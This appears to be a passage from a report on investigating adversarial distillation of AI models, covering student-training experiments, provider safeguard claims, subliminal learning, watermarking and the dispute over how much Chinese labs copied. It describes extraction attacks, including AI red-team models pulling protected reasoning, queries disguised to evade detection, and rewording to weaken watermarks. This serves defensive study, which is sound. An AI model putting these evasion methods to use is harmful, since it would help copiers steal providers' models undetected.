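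As with other privacy accounting, answers with a low privacy loss can still be useful to a copier. All the teachers might agree on how to fix a common programming error, so the answer would have almost no privacy loss, but a weak student could still learn from it. A copier who sends such ordinary questions would look much like a busy customer. Most language models also have no set of separately trained teachers, so an investigator would have to build them to calculate the privacy loss.

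### Training a student on the transcript

A more direct method is to train a model on the logged answers, as the adversary would. The investigator picks an open model similar to the one the adversary probably has and tests it before and after the training. Suppose the results on a programming test are as follows.

| Student | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40% |
| Trained on a tenth of the transcript | 50% |
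| Trained on the whole transcript | 58% |
| Trained on the same prompts, answered by a public model | 52% |

The whole transcript raised the score by 18 points, but the adversary could have gained 12 of those by sending the same prompts to a public model. Only the other 6 depended on access to the provider's model. Without the comparison in the last row, the provider would attribute all 18 points to the breach. Claude Haiku's improvement from answering its own questions, described earlier, is a reason to take such comparisons seriously. If comparable open models took four months to improve from 52 to 58 percent, the transcript may have saved the adversary about four months of progress on this skill.

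In the second row, the score was still rising between a tenth of the transcript and the full transcript, so answers from an unlogged session would probably have raised it further. If the score had leveled off early, the missing answers would matter less, provided they covered the same subjects.

The investigator also has to check whether the adversary sent questions from the test, because a student trained on the answers would score well by remembering them. If the original model has dangerous abilities, the student may acquire some of them, so the provider should guard the student as carefully as the original.

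The 58 percent is a demonstrated minimum for what someone could score with this open model and the transcript. It doesn't establish whether the adversary has actually trained such a model.

Two providers have published experiments of this kind. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) reports a test of how much a student model gains from a teacher's exact reasoning. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI trained one student on exact reasoning from a teacher in the class of its Astra models, and another, from the same base model, on the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The student trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

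OpenAI then gave both students a small amount of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. The student trained on exact reasoning stayed ahead when both could reason at the greatest length, but the student trained on summaries was slightly ahead when they had less room to reason. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, omits this exception and says only that exact reasoning won. The exception matters to an investigator because a transcript containing only summaries could be worth nearly as much to some adversaries as one containing exact reasoning.

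In the same experiment, students trained on examples from coding and defensive security work also acquired general skills that would help with attacks. An investigator who finds only defensive questions in the log therefore can't conclude that the adversary learned nothing useful for attacks.

许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, in Anthropic's programming experiment, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Training on summarized reasoning gave a score of 71.8 percent, so access to the exact reasoning added 8.6 points. The report gives no score for the student before training, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 71.8 percent came from Claude.

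### What a 90 percent cut in harvested data means

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) claims that new safeguards have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent, which the company describes as early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the claim refers to the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted, which Anthropic put at 10 to 100 times lower than before.

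This is probably a real achievement, but it doesn't mean that distillers now gain 90 percent less. Distillers who can no longer get the reasoning can still train on final answers and summaries, which don't count as extracted reasoning. The figure also presumably covers only the distillers that Anthropic can identify, so any who changed their methods and escaped notice would have made the reduction look larger than it was.

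A student can keep most of its gains even if its data was in fact cut by 90 percent. In the example above, a tenth of the transcript produced 10 of the 18 points. To estimate how much a reduction in tokens reduces ability, Anthropic would have to train students on the amounts of data that distillers could collect before and after the change.

许 also reports that Anthropic closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. The US agencies' advisory gives a figure in the billions, but the two may be compatible, since the advisory describes successful extraction and 许 describes refused traffic. The traffic figure may also include the text that distillers sent, which for an agent can be many times longer than the replies.

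OpenAI tested its safeguards by having six AI models attack its systems in conditions meant to resemble normal service. 新智元 reports that the models obtained protected reasoning from an earlier turn of the conversation in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its old defenses, and in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current turn, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. If a breach involved the older system and its answers are missing, an investigator could use these rates to guess roughly how much exact reasoning leaked, though a human team may be better or worse at extracting it than the six models.

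### Why a weak student sets no upper bound

The adversary's student may still learn a lot from the transcript even if the investigator's student learns little. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test defenses right after distillation, though a copier may keep training the student. They found that some defenses that look effective at that stage fail after reinforcement learning. At that point, data that is easy to get from current services improved the student's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

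This partly conflicts with the providers' emphasis on protecting exact reasoning. OpenAI's mixed results after a little reinforcement learning fall between the two. An investigator should at least give the student this further training before reporting what it gained.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the adversary collected and how much computing power was available for training. A provider can count the outputs but usually has to guess the computing power. The adversary may also start from a better model than any the investigator can use.

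The adversary's model may also have learned from other providers' models. The US advisory says that DeepSeek and Moonshot drew on several American companies' models. Each provider can train a student only on its own transcript, but the adversary can combine them all. For example, it might get hard programming problems from one provider's model and grades for attempts at them from another's, and neither provider's test would measure their combined effect.

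A student can even pick up traits that nobody can find in the text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) call this *subliminal learning*. They told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained another copy of the same base model on the numbers, which contained no reference to owls. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

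Ability can also pass this way. In a small image-recognition experiment, a student learned to recognize more than half of a set of handwritten digits, although it had trained only on the teacher's outputs unrelated to digits, for images of random noise. This happened because teacher and student began with the same parameters. Imitating the teacher on any input then tends to pull all of the student's parameters toward the teacher's, including those that matter for other tasks.

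The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, so it is probably a minor concern for a provider whose rivals train their own models from scratch. It is a larger concern for a company that fine-tuned an open model, because an adversary can download the same model and use it as the student. The investigator should also use that base model as the student and test it on skills that don't appear in the transcript.

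### Copying with ordinary-looking queries

Ari Karchmer (2023) proved that a provider can't, in general, rule out copying by showing that the queries looked like any other customer's. The proof covers every efficient defense that judges clients by the pattern of their queries and lets honest clients through. For models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, no such defense can stop every copier. The proof assumes that a well-known problem in cryptography, solving yes-or-no equations when some of the answers are wrong, is as hard as researchers believe.

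The copier in the proof disguises its queries as the random examples an honest client might send, but holds a secret that makes the answers far more informative. Without that secret, an investigator reading the log has no efficient test that can distinguish these queries from an honest client's.

Nobody seems to have carried out such an attack on a large language model, and the proof doesn't show that anyone could. The campaigns that providers have described were repetitive enough to stand out. Providers can only describe campaigns they notice, so these cases are little evidence of how many copiers went unnoticed.

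### Testing the suspected copy

Once a rival releases a model, investigators can examine it for traces of the original. A provider can prepare for this by *watermarking* its answers. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary in half at each step, then slightly favors one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how often the text uses favored tokens.

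Tom Sander and colleagues (2024) found that a student model trained on watermarked text weakly favors the same tokens as the watermark. Suppose a provider collects 10,000 tokens from the suspected copy and finds that 5,300 are in the half that the watermark favors. Chance alone would give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so a surplus of at least 300 would occur about once in a billion tries. The provider has to count each repeated phrase only once, because repeats would make the surplus look more significant than it is.

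*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a model's reasoning, rewriting it before it is sent, either to make it less useful for training or to plant a watermark that the provider can later verify in a student. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A provider that does this must log the altered answers, because if it trained its own student on the original ones, its estimate of what the adversary gained would be too high.

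A watermark in a rival's model shows that the rival trained on the provider's text, or on text from another model trained on it. The rival might have found that text on public websites, where customers post many AI answers, without ever querying the provider's model. A provider that gave each suspicious account its own watermark could rule out most of these explanations. A rival that did copy the model may weaken the watermark by having another model reword the answers. The watermark's strength in the rival's model depends on how much watermarked text went into training, so it is a poor measure of how much ability that model gained.

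Logits offer another test, if the suspected service returns enough of them. Finlayson and colleagues show that the space containing a model's logits is a signature that can identify the model behind a service. This test would detect someone secretly reselling access to the original or running stolen parameters, but not distillation, because a student trained only on text has its own last layer and therefore a different signature.

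### How much distillation explains rivals' progress

The US agencies say that distillation is "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic gives a measurement that separates the contribution of distillation from that of the companies' own work.

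Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, regard distillation as a serious threat and recommend sanctions, but they call the amount of ability it transfers "unclear and disputed". Another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a company's own training data and don't always improve the result. They add that Chinese companies also make real advances of their own. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the central question raised by Anthropic's accusations, and notes that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini.

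CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, takes a position between these, arguing that distillation helps China's AI industry remain a faster follower. This claim is more modest than the agencies' and easier to reconcile with the evidence. A rival's answers can help a company catch up quickly on skills the rival already has, but they help less with skills that no model has yet.

Counting exchanges doesn't settle the dispute over how much was copied. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million tokens, a tiny amount next to the trillions used in a model's main training. But the final stages of training need far less data. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to teach smaller models to reason. By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have made a large difference, and even DeepSeek's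 150,000 could have been useful.

The companies making the accusations also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic presents distillation as a reason for stricter controls on chip exports, and OpenAI has endorsed bills on the subject. The accused companies would prefer to credit their own research. The most informative evidence would come from comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the distilled answers and one without. Only the accused companies could do this exactly, since outsiders have neither their base models nor the rest of their data.
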